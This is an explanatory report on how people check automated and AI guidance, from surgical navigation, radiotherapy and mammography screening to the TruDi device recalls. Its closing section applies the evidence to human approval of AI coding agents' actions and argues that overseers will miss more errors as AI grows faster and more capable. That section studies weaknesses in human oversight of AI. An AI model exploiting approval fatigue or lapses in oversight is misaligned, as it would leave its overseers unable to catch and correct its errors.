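| Blood vessels | 224 | 43 (19.2%) | 3.0 mm |
| Brain surface | 40 | 2 (5.0%) | 5.3 mm |

*Compensation of Navigation Inaccuracies with the Aid of Microscope Integration* (2023), from Brainlab, the company that makes the navigation software, lists successful verification against vessels in all 242 cases. But according to the original paper, the images in 18 of those cases were too poor for the comparison, which leaves 224. Excluding the 18 hardly changes the rate of mismatches, but it means the check was impossible in about 7% of the cases where the surgeon tried it.

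Almost one vessel check in five found a mismatch. Brain shift is a likely cause, and no check can reveal it before the surgeon opens the dura. Poor initial registration does not explain the mismatches, because the error averaged only 0.84 mm in patients registered before the incision. Brain shift cannot explain the two mismatches at the bone, because bone does not sag. The published average and spread for those two imply corrections of about 1 mm and 11 mm. The Marburg team suspects that exchanging the sterile and nonsterile parts of the reference frame disturbed its position, as probably happened with one of the Stockholm patients.

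The same surgeon performed the check and judged the result, and nobody used a second method to measure the alignments that looked right, so the true rate of misalignment could be higher than 19%. The projection also reveals little about errors in depth. Brainlab describes every detected misalignment as successfully corrected, but the surgeon moved the picture until it matched, which almost guaranteed a match at that spot. A tumor several centimeters deeper may have shifted by a different amount.

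Even so, these numbers help explain why a surgeon might keep checking. The share of checks that find something combines the earlier model's error rate and chance of finding an error. At 19.2%, checking is worthwhile if the average loss avoided is just over five times the loss caused by checking, compared with more than 42 times at the 2.4% found with bone. A surgeon who finds a mismatch in every fifth patient is also often reminded that the system can be wrong. The paper doesn't show whether the surgeon's thoroughness changed over the four years.

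The rechecks by Stieglitz and colleagues also followed a fixed schedule, so neither study can show how often surgeons recheck when no protocol requires it and nobody is collecting the results. Measuring that would require observers in the operating room or automatic records of when the surgeon tests a landmark.

### Approving outlines while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, clinic staff check software's work under time pressure as they adjust the treatment to the patient's anatomy on the day. The patient lies on the treatment table while a scanner takes new images. Software, increasingly based on AI, outlines the nearby organs and helps to outline the target. Staff inspect and correct the outlines, the computer calculates a new plan, and staff approve it before the machine delivers the radiation.

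Clinics commonly report that the process takes 15 to 40 minutes, depending on the equipment and the part of the body. In the pelvis, the bladder keeps filling and gas moves through the bowel while staff check the outlines, so a longer check may produce a better outline of anatomy that has since changed. Many clinics therefore take another image just before treatment. Repeating a scan during surgery takes time and adds radiation exposure, but a longer check in radiotherapy can also reduce the accuracy it was meant to protect.

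Staff often change at least some of the outlines, usually by small amounts. These corrections show that staff look at the outlines and are willing to overrule the software, but the correction rate alone doesn't show how well they check, because it also depends on how often the software makes errors. As a hypothetical example, if the software made an important error in 40% of sessions and staff corrected 90% of those errors, they would make corrections in 36% of sessions.

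A year later, the correction rate has fallen to 18%. If the software now makes errors in 20% of sessions and staff still catch 90% of them, uncorrected errors remain in 2% of sessions. If the software still makes errors in 40% of sessions and staff now catch only 45% of them, uncorrected errors remain in 22%. The clinic would record the same correction rate in both cases. To tell them apart, it could have someone who hasn't seen the software's outlines draw new ones on a random sample of the images without time pressure.

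An unchanged outline is ambiguous for a similar reason. The staff member may have examined every slice and found nothing wrong, or may have pressed "approve" after a glance. Experts also draw the same organ slightly differently, so a correction may reflect personal preference rather than an error.

### Outcomes of screening programs

Breast screening studies can be much larger, because programs can follow hundreds of thousands of women and learn which of them develop cancer. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 US mammography centers, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20.

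In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger comparison of about 626,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Among the 107 who had read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

Radiologists following false marks could explain the extra biopsies in the 2007 study, and radiologists taking missing marks as reassurance could explain the lower sensitivity in the 2015 study. But neither study assigned the software at random or sorted the cancers by whether the software had marked them. Radiologists may have ordered more biopsies at first because they were still learning which marks to ignore. Both studies tested an older generation of software, so their results are not a guide to current products.

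The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested modern AI in breast cancer screening of more than 105,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram's risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between scheduled screenings.

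The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for being no worse than standard screening. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported program also reduced the number of readings by 44%. This is strong evidence that the program as a whole works, but it does not show how carefully the radiologists searched the images the AI had left unmarked.

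Better software can hide a decline in checking, because a program's sensitivity can rise even when its radiologists almost stop searching for unmarked cancers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program's software marks 80 of 100 cancers in its first year. The radiologists accept 76 of these marks and find 10 of the 20 unmarked cancers, for a total of 86. Three years later, improved software marks 90 of 100 cancers. The radiologists accept 86 of these marks and find only one of the 10 unmarked cancers, for a total of 87. The program finds slightly more cancers, although the share of unmarked cancers that its radiologists find has fallen from half to a tenth.

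The later program is still better for patients. The decline would matter if the software's performance suddenly dropped, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine or a faulty update, and the program was relying on its radiologists to notice. To measure how well they check, a program would need to count the cancers the software missed and how many of those the radiologists found.

MASAI also randomized women rather than radiologists, so the same radiologist could read mammograms in both groups. Its results cannot show what effect many years of AI use will have on the radiologists' own searching, for the reasons Wang and Baiocchi give.

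### TruDi: recalls, reports and lawsuits

Outcomes of surgical navigation are harder to track, and much of the public information comes from accidents. The FDA linked navigation errors to deaths and serious injuries in a 2017 warning, which appears in the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017). It believed that many factors contributed and that no system was riskier than the others. More recently, attention has focused on TruDi, a system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021.

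The evidence on TruDi consists of recalls, incident reports and lawsuits, which differ in how much they establish. In a recall, the company acknowledges a defect and the regulator classifies it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes one recall, and copies of FDA's records in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2024) and RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describe three more.

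| Recall began | Product | Units | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Incorrect calibration |
| September 2023 | System used with certain curettes (scraping instruments) | 141 | Tip displayed in the wrong place |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Incorrect calibration |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapter used with certain patient trackers | 1,198 | Possible failure to meet the specified accuracy |

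These records establish that some TruDi equipment could show an instrument in the wrong place or might not be accurate enough, but not that anyone was hurt. None of them lists AI as the cause, although the FDA attributed the 2023 problem to a software design change, which is a broad category.

The 2021 record is unusually explicit that the surgeon was supposed to catch the error. It lists possible damage to the carotid artery or the optic nerve "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error." A surgeon would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it by touching a visible landmark with the suction tip, but a check with a different, correctly calibrated pointer would have missed it.

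Incident reports are weaker evidence than recalls because they are unconfirmed. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven TruDi malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the company added AI. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, in most cases after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

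The most serious claims come from two Texas lawsuits. In both cases, the same surgeon used TruDi during a sinus operation, and the patient had a stroke after an injury to a carotid artery. The lawsuits allege that the system's AI contributed. One also alleges that Acclarent, the Integra subsidiary that sold TruDi, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Reuters also does not link either injury to a recalled product.

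The first patient's lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon did not realize how close he was to the carotid artery. Reuters could not see the records, which are under a protective order. If this is accurate, the surgeon could have followed a wrong display, or he could have lost track of his position while the display was right. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need the recorded instrument positions and some account of whether the surgeon had checked the display against the anatomy.

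It is also unclear how AI would have produced such an error. Reuters reports that the machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short route between two points chosen by the surgeon. The instrument's position comes from another part of the system. According to Innolitics' copy of the regulatory summary, a pad generates a magnetic field and a sensor in the instrument's tip responds to it. A bad registration or a miscalibrated instrument could misplace the tip without any AI. The new software could still have affected the display in some other way, but the injuries occurring after the AI was added does not show that it did.

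### Why incident reports give no rate

Reports rose from eight to at least 100, roughly a ninefold increase per year, but estimating the change in risk also requires knowing how many TruDi operations surgeons performed and how likely staff were to report a problem. If both tripled, reports would rise ninefold even if the system were exactly as safe as before. Publicity, lawsuits and a recall that asks customers to report problems can all make people more likely to report. If the number of operations had fallen instead, the same reports would point to a much larger increase in risk.

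FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate event rates, track changes in rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and some reports are inaccurate. The database also lacks reliable information on how often each device is used, which is needed to calculate a rate. According to Reuters, the agency sometimes receives several reports about one incident. FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts the total for all devices at more than two million reports a year, and that volume alone makes thorough investigation difficult.

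The reports are also a poor measure of checking. The database has fields for the device's age, its operator, the patient's outcome and whether the manufacturer examined the device afterward, but none for whether the user compared the machine's output with an independent reference. That information appears only if someone includes it in the description of the event. An investigator who reads that a surgeon followed a wrong display may assume that the surgeon never checked, although the surgeon may have checked by touching a landmark near the entry point, where the alignment was still good.

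### Checks that worked

Incident reports contain some successful checks, because a report of inaccurate navigation means that someone noticed. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analyzed 1,565 FDA reports from 2018 to 2022. Of the 1,857 events reported, 427 involved imprecise navigation and only 23 were complications in patients. Surgeons were more likely to abandon the navigation when it was imprecise than when it had another problem (odds ratio 1.50), so at least some of them recognized that the display was wrong and stopped using it.

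These figures can't show what share of errors surgeons catch, because no report exists when, for example, a display is 3 mm off but nobody notices and the patient is unharmed. Surgeons may also work around a small mismatch without reporting it. Harm also affects which errors people notice. Leaks of the fluid around the brain were much more common in reports of imprecision than in reports of other device problems (odds ratio 16.5, with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 74). Imprecise guidance may well have caused some of those leaks, but a surgeon who discovers a leak also has a strong reason to test the navigation, and so may find an error that would otherwise have gone unreported.

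Medtronic recalled 1,867 trackers after a growing number of complaints that users could not verify their navigation instruments during surgery, according to RecallCheck's *AxiEM Non-Invasive Patient Tracker* (2022), another copy of an FDA record. Users must have been attempting the verification step to have this complaint, but the system may have required the step before it would continue. If so, the complaints provide little evidence of what surgeons do when checking is optional.

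Manufacturers sometimes respond to a fault by asking users to do more checks. In 2019, Medtronic warned customers that some combinations of its devices could misplace the thin electrodes that surgeons implant deep in the brain. Its instructions included testing the navigation on several known landmarks before relying on it, according to the FDA record. The record shows that surgeons received this advice, but finding out whether they followed it, and for how long, would require later observation.

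These sources record almost nothing about a surgeon who tests the display in every operation for ten years and always finds it accurate. No one files a report, and the checks don't change the patients' outcomes. The German survey includes such surgeons but relies entirely on their own accounts. The Marburg series comes closest to recording their work because it includes the 181 vessel checks that found nothing wrong, but it covers only one surgeon, who was collecting data for a study.

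Hospitals could get better evidence from the navigation systems' log files. The Marburg team used them after the operation to find the size of each correction. Such logs could also record every time a surgeon held a tracked pointer still on a landmark, so that a hospital could compare a surgeon's first year with the fifth and see whether rechecks continued late in long operations. The logs would still not show whether the surgeon had taken in what was on the screen, which many of the students in Berlin failed to do.

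## Trials of ways to keep people checking

A hospital could learn from log files that its surgeons' checks were declining, but it would still need a way to improve them. Based on the earlier inequality, p × d × L > c, it could make checks quicker or easier, make them more likely to find errors, or show surgeons when an error is likely so that they check then. It could also give part of the check to another machine.

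### An AI second opinion

People are poor at judging whether a scan lines up with an X-ray, so Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to advise them (*Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*). They used scans and X-rays of five cadaver pelvises, added simulated X-rays, and ran registration software 100 times on each image from varied starting positions. They counted a registration as good if its average target error was below 2 mm. The AI was right 76% of the time on cadavers left out of its training.

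Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 registrations alone, 12 with the AI's advice and 12 with the advice plus explanations. The explanations included a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the AI. They also included conformal prediction, a method that uses cases with known answers to set a cutoff for ruling out verdicts, so that the remaining verdicts include the right one about 90% of the time. If the method rules out neither "accept" nor "reject," the AI counts as unsure.

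Participants were 54.7% accurate alone, about 71% accurate with the AI's advice, and 68.1% accurate when the advice came with explanations. They reported a lower workload with the AI but often failed to override it when it was wrong. The explanations helped with some of the AI's errors but did not raise overall accuracy.

The difference between 71% and 68.1% is too small to mean anything. Each set of 12 contained equal numbers of four kinds of case, and the researchers weighted the results by how common each kind was in the full test data:

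accuracy = 0.226 × a₁ + 0.534 × a₂ + 0.188 × a₃ + 0.051 × a₄

Here a₁ is the share of correct human judgments on good registrations the AI accepted, a₂ on bad ones it rejected, a₃ on bad ones it accepted, and a₄ on good ones it rejected. Each person judged three cases of each kind, so a₂ is based on 15 judgments. One different answer would change the total by 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself.

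The weights also show that about 72% of the registrations in the test data were bad. Someone who rejected every registration would have been right 72% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had the AI's help. The AI accepted about 26% of the bad registrations and 82% of the good ones. In the earlier example, 5% of registrations were bad, and 2.3% of those accepted after a human check were still bad. With this AI checking instead, that figure would be about 1.7%. This modest improvement assumes that the AI would do as well on living patients as on cadavers.

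*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), which appears to be a later version of the study, also reports that the AI alone was the most accurate. Participants understood the AI better with explanations than with advice alone, but their trust and workload did not differ significantly. The abstract also reports that people working with the AI had better sensitivity and specificity than "standalone approaches." If those include the AI alone, this result and the accuracy result can't come from the same mix of cases, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity.

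### Explanations that point to a place

A much larger experiment compared two kinds of explanation with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician examined eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of them. One group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

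| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes saved about four seconds and helped physicians accept good advice, but showed no sign of helping them catch bad advice. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they had boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as reliance without verification. The boxes might instead have made advice quicker to verify, but then physicians who had them should have rejected more of the wrong advice.

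The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. The physicians also had no deadline. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared marked and unmarked X-rays, but all of the advice was correct, so it provides no evidence about catching errors.

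Other results are mixed. In a study of ten sonographers estimating fetal age, an AI's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but the further gain was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found both positive and negative effects of explanations and displays of uncertainty.

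The form of an AI's explanation seems to affect how well experts judge its advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists used a large language model. Radiologists made the best diagnoses, and judged better when to rely on the model, when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions, possibly because a list has no reasoning steps to check against the image.

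### Showing where the guidance is uncertain

Displaying uncertainty could help people decide what to check when time is limited. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's next 1,000 registrations will be bad and its surgeons have time to recheck 200. If they choose at random, they will recheck about 10 of the bad ones. If the 200 with the highest displayed uncertainty include 30 of the bad ones, rechecking those instead will cover three times as many.

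If the displayed uncertainty is unrelated to the real error, the surgeons are back to rechecking 10. They may also be more confident about the other 40 because the display marked them as safe. Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2018) warn in *On the Ambiguity of Registration Uncertainty* that such misplaced confidence could have severe consequences for patients.

They also distinguish uncertainty about position from uncertainty about what lies at a given place. For example, the software might be unsure by 3 mm where a point in the middle of a large tumor has moved, yet be certain that the point is still inside the tumor. At the tumor's edge, an uncertainty of 1 mm could lead the surgeon to remove healthy brain. A color map of positional uncertainty would make the middle look more worrying than the edge, although the edge matters more to the surgeon.

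Whether uncertainty tracks error is something researchers can measure. Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019), in *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, used 23 pairs of ultrasound scans of patients with brain tumors, taken before and during surgery. Their software matched recognizable features in the two scans and estimated how the tissue between them had moved. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each estimate an uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one matched feature at a distance r, the formula reduces to

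uncertainty² = 1 − exp(−2r²/a)

where a controls how far the feature's influence extends. The uncertainty is 0 at the feature and approaches 1 far away from it. The measured movement does not appear in the formula, so if the software matches the wrong feature, the uncertainty there will be 0 however large the error is.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on landmarks whose true movement they knew. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, averaged 0.29 for landmarks that people had marked and 0.40 for landmarks that software had found. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the more uncertain of two landmarks would have the larger error about 60% of the time in the first group and 64% in the second, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers concluded that the relationship might be too weak for practical use.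 One likely reason for the weak correlation is that a landmark far from any matched feature gets a high uncertainty even if the tissue there has barely moved.

Other methods may do better. *Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models* (2025) proposes a way to add uncertainty estimates to existing registration networks. But *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) found that none of the 41 methods it examined estimates uncertainty for individual cases.

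Little is known about how surgeons would use displays of uncertainty. Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues, in *Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection*, had six clinicians and three computer scientists try several versions in a game about removing a tumor. The surgeons preferred to see the uncertainty near their probe, as a number in millimeters. That format is convenient, but surgeons already have a number in millimeters, the fiducial error, which is a poor guide to accuracy at the target. Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues, who work on images of the brain's nerve fibers, note that there is only limited evidence that such displays influence neurosurgeons' decisions.

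### Software that checks the registration

Another program could check the registration and alert someone only when the alignment looks wrong. *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* (Chahrour, Obeid and colleagues, 2026) describes one for radiotherapy, where clinicians align CT and MR brain scans before planning treatment. The program compares the scans in 25 small blocks around the skull, estimates the probability that each block is well aligned, and flags the registration if the average probability is below 0.587.

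The researchers tested the program on 41 patients whose scans had not been used to develop it. For each patient, they used a physician-approved registration and a bad one made by shifting and rotating one of the scans. The program flagged all 41 bad registrations and accepted 39 of the 41 approved ones. If 1% of registrations were bad, these rates would produce about five false alarms for every error caught, compared with about 30 for the human checker in the earlier example. However, catching 41 out of 41 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

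A more realistic test used seven further patients whose first registrations physicians had rejected and corrected during ordinary work. The program flagged all seven rejected registrations and accepted six of the seven corrected ones. But physicians had already caught these errors by eye, so the test does not show whether the program catches errors that physicians miss. The program's examples of good registrations were also ones that physicians had approved, so it may have learned to accept any kind of misalignment they regularly overlook.

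Software has been less successful at checking scans against X-rays. Cho and colleagues' 2026 review of surgical robots describes an earlier automatic check that failed in over 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for. Unberath and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide a small error that still matters to the patient. With a 2 mm cutoff, for example, a 1.9 mm error passes, even in a narrow pedicle.

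None of these tests measured how people behave once they have an automatic check. A surgeon who is warned of bad registrations may stop touching landmarks, which would leave the automatic check as the only safeguard. A program that compares two stored scans also can't detect a reference frame that slips after the scans were taken.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Recording their own answer first should make people anchor less on a machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

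The AI gave each finding a probability and added a red flag if it was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above 60% have almost the same evidence, so a jump in diagnoses at that point measures the flag's influence. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 for those who made their own judgment first.

So judging first reduced the flag's influence but did not make the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad. The table shows their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree on.

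| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, judging first would improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on 6%. At that rate, judging first would be worthwhile only if following a wrong output did about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a missed cancer or a screw in the spinal canal, but not of most findings on a routine X-ray.

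The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's flags revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments. They revised only about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the flags, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Compared with radiologists who saw the AI from the start, they rated it as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Judging first did not detectably slow the radiologists, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual speeds varied so much that the published figures are compatible with a true difference of more than a minute in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite other ways of getting people to think before accepting advice, such as showing it only on request or after a delay. These reduced people's reliance on AI and improved some measures of performance, but took more time.

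The best evidence under time pressure comes from the alien puzzles, where hurried people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed poor advice less often than those who saw it from the start. None of the participants were medical experts. A surgeon could do something similar by saying where the pointer should appear on the scan before looking at the screen. This would take a few seconds at a landmark the surgeon was going to touch anyway.

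### Practice with machine failures

Trainers can also let people experience the machine's failures before they depend on it. In the Berlin life-support experiments, this made students more watchful for the kind of failure they had experienced, whether missed alarms or wrong diagnoses, but not for the other kind.

A course for surgeons would therefore need to include each important kind of failure. One exercise could turn the reference frame slightly after registration, another could use a bent drill guide, and a third could match the scan to the neighboring vertebra. The extra time would be spent mainly in training, because students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer over their later checks. The Berlin experiments lasted only hours, so nobody knows how often surgeons would have to repeat the exercises.

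Radiology departments could continue the practice during routine work by adding a few old cases in which the software missed a known cancer, and telling the radiologist the answer afterward. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 100 extra mammograms into ordinary screening, and their experiment suggests that this is feasible. Adding one case for every 50 real ones would increase the number of cases to read by 2%.

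The added cases would also provide a catch rate for estimating the machine's true error rate. Suppose a radiologist catches 15 of 50 added errors, or 30%, and finds software errors in 0.15% of real cases. Dividing 0.15% by 0.3 gives an estimated true error rate of 0.5%. This estimate would be rough, because 15 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 18% to 45%. It would also be too low if the added errors were easier to spot than real ones.

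### A fresh image before an irreversible step

A new X-ray, scan or ultrasound image gives the surgeon evidence that earlier images can't provide. It is most useful while the surgeon can still easily change course, as with the X-ray of a wire in a drilled channel.

The clearest benefits are in soft tissue, which moves during the operation. *Navigated Intraoperative 3D Ultrasound in Glioblastoma Surgery*, from Marburg, reports that a new ultrasound scan gave surgeons a rough idea of brain shift and registration accuracy "at a glance." In one case in five, the scan led them to remove more tumor. That figure measures how often scans revealed remaining tumor, not how often they revealed registration errors. Ultrasound adds no radiation, so surgeons can repeat it as often as time allows.

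Surgeons need to see the evidence for the guidance when they want to check it. In *Navigated hepatic tumor resection using intraoperative ultrasound imaging*, one screen layout drew the computer's model of a liver tumor on the live ultrasound image, so the surgeon could see whether the two matched. The standard layout for removing the tumor instead showed two views of the model and the distance from the instrument to the tumor's edge. The distance is useful for cutting, but the surgeon has to return to the ultrasound to check whether it is right.

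A new CT scan can also replace an inaccurate registration with a better one. In *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality*, a study of epilepsy operations, registration from such a scan had an average initial target error of 0.74 mm. The earlier measurements of drift show how much of that accuracy a team can lose by the end of an operation. Each scan takes about ten minutes and adds a dose of radiation, so repeating it before every dangerous step is impractical.

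An automatic check could help decide which patients need the scan. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 registrations are bad and a new scan reveals 90% of the bad ones. Scanning everyone would find 45 of them and take 167 hours. If software first flags 90% of the bad registrations and 5% of the good ones, scanning only the flagged patients would find about 40 and take 15 hours. The calculation covers only errors already present when the software runs.

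### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | How it changes the check | Main test | Cost in time | Tested on experts under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI second opinion | Adds information, or replaces the check if people copy it | Five engineers | Not reported | No |
| Boxes on the image | Adds information | 220 physicians | About 4 seconds less than typical examples | No |
| Uncertainty display | Adds information if it tracks the error | Game with nine participants | Probably small | No |
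| Automatic registration check | Replaces part of the human check | Scans of 48 patients | Review of each flagged case | No |
| Own judgment first | Adds effort | 19 veterinary radiologists | No detectable increase | No, only on laypeople |
| Practice with failures | Adds effort, mostly in training | Engineering students | Training sessions | No |
| Fresh image | Adds information | Series of real operations | About 10 minutes for a scan-based registration | Used in real operations, without a controlled test |

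Time pressure is likely to weaken remedies that rely on the expert's effort. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, every answer defaulted to "no", and a single button revealed the AI's output. A radiologist in a hurry could have pressed the button at once, recording a provisional "no" for all 33 findings without looking for any of them.

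## What the evidence implies for human oversight of fast AI systems

Programmers press a similar button many times a day when they work with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or editing files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before doing either. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

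Many plans for keeping AI safe depend on a person who approves its actions or can stop them. Surgeons and radiologists already oversee machines in this way, with years of training and often good evidence to check against. If even they miss a machine's errors, people who oversee faster and more capable AI may miss more.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four steps:

1. Trained experts miss many of a machine's errors about positions in the body, even when they have evidence that would reveal them.
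2. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, time is shorter or the evidence is weaker.
3. People who oversee fast, capable AI will have to find rarer errors in less time and with weaker evidence.
4. They will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors than surgeons and radiologists do.

Reading experiments support the claim about experts well. Experienced British screeners, for instance, missed many more cancers when they used software that had not marked those cancers. The evidence from surgery is weaker because engineers, students and other volunteers made most of the judgments in the simulations. The surgeon in Marburg, who had a clear reference and a fixed routine, did find many mismatches.

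Strong evidence shows that people miss more errors when errors are rare, but the evidence on deadlines is weaker. The clearest result on deadlines comes from laypeople solving puzzles, and the experiment with pathology experts was inconclusive. The claim about people who oversee AI is the hardest to assess, because AI outputs range from formal proofs to personal advice, and some are far easier to check than others.

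Even if all the steps hold, people could miss a larger share of errors while fewer errors get through. If an AI system is wrong 10% of the time and people miss half of its errors, 5% of its outputs are uncorrected errors. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and people miss 90% of its errors, only 0.9% of its outputs are uncorrected errors. But people also give better systems more important work. If each of the better system's errors does ten times as much harm, the total harm almost doubles.

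### When a check improves the result

A checker can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. Let p be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the checker catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly overturns. Checking improves accuracy when the checker corrects more outputs than they spoil:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

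Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

p > f / (d + f)

Suppose the checker catches 30% of errors (d = 0.3) and overturns 2% of correct outputs (f = 0.02). Checking then improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

| Machine's error rate | Accuracy without the checker | Accuracy with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| 6.25% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
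| 3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With the best machine in the table, the checker corrects three errors in every 1,000 outputs and spoils about 20 correct ones. A checker who was useful at first can therefore start to do more harm than good as the machine improves, even if the checker's skill stays the same. People may adapt by overruling the machine less often, which lowers both d and f. If d falls to 0.15 and f to 0.005, the break-even rate drops to 3.2%.

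The rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following a wrong output does harm L and overturning a correct one does harm F, checking reduces total harm when

p > (f × F) / (d × L + f × F)

If following a machine error is ten times as bad as needlessly overruling the machine, the break-even rate falls from 6.25% to 0.66%. If needlessly overruling it is twice as bad as following an error, as it could be when a checker dismisses a correct cancer diagnosis, the rate rises to 11.8%. Time spent checking raises the rate further.

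The result changes more when a rejection only makes the machine try again. Suppose that each new attempt has the same chance of being wrong, and the checker keeps rejecting attempts until one seems acceptable. The share of errors among the accepted outputs is then

p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

This is lower than p whenever d is greater than f, so any checker who rejects a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones improves accuracy, however good the machine is. With the 3% machine in the table, accuracy rises to 97.8%, with about three extra attempts per 100 outputs. This is why the imperfect registration check described earlier could cut bad registrations from 5% to 2.3%. If its rejections had been final, it would have improved accuracy only when more than 23.5% of registrations were bad. But repeating doesn't help if the machine makes the same mistake every time.

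### Laypeople checking a language model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They recruited more than 420 people online and used GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents, difficult science and deception detection.

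On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

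The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong (p = 0.213), which works out to about eight more correct answers on 46 questions and four more on 76.

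Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of overreliance, but even careful people would probably gain more when the AI's first answer was right, because the correct answer was then on the screen. When the first answer was wrong, the second might be wrong too. People also favored the first answer even when the second was correct, which is better evidence of overreliance.

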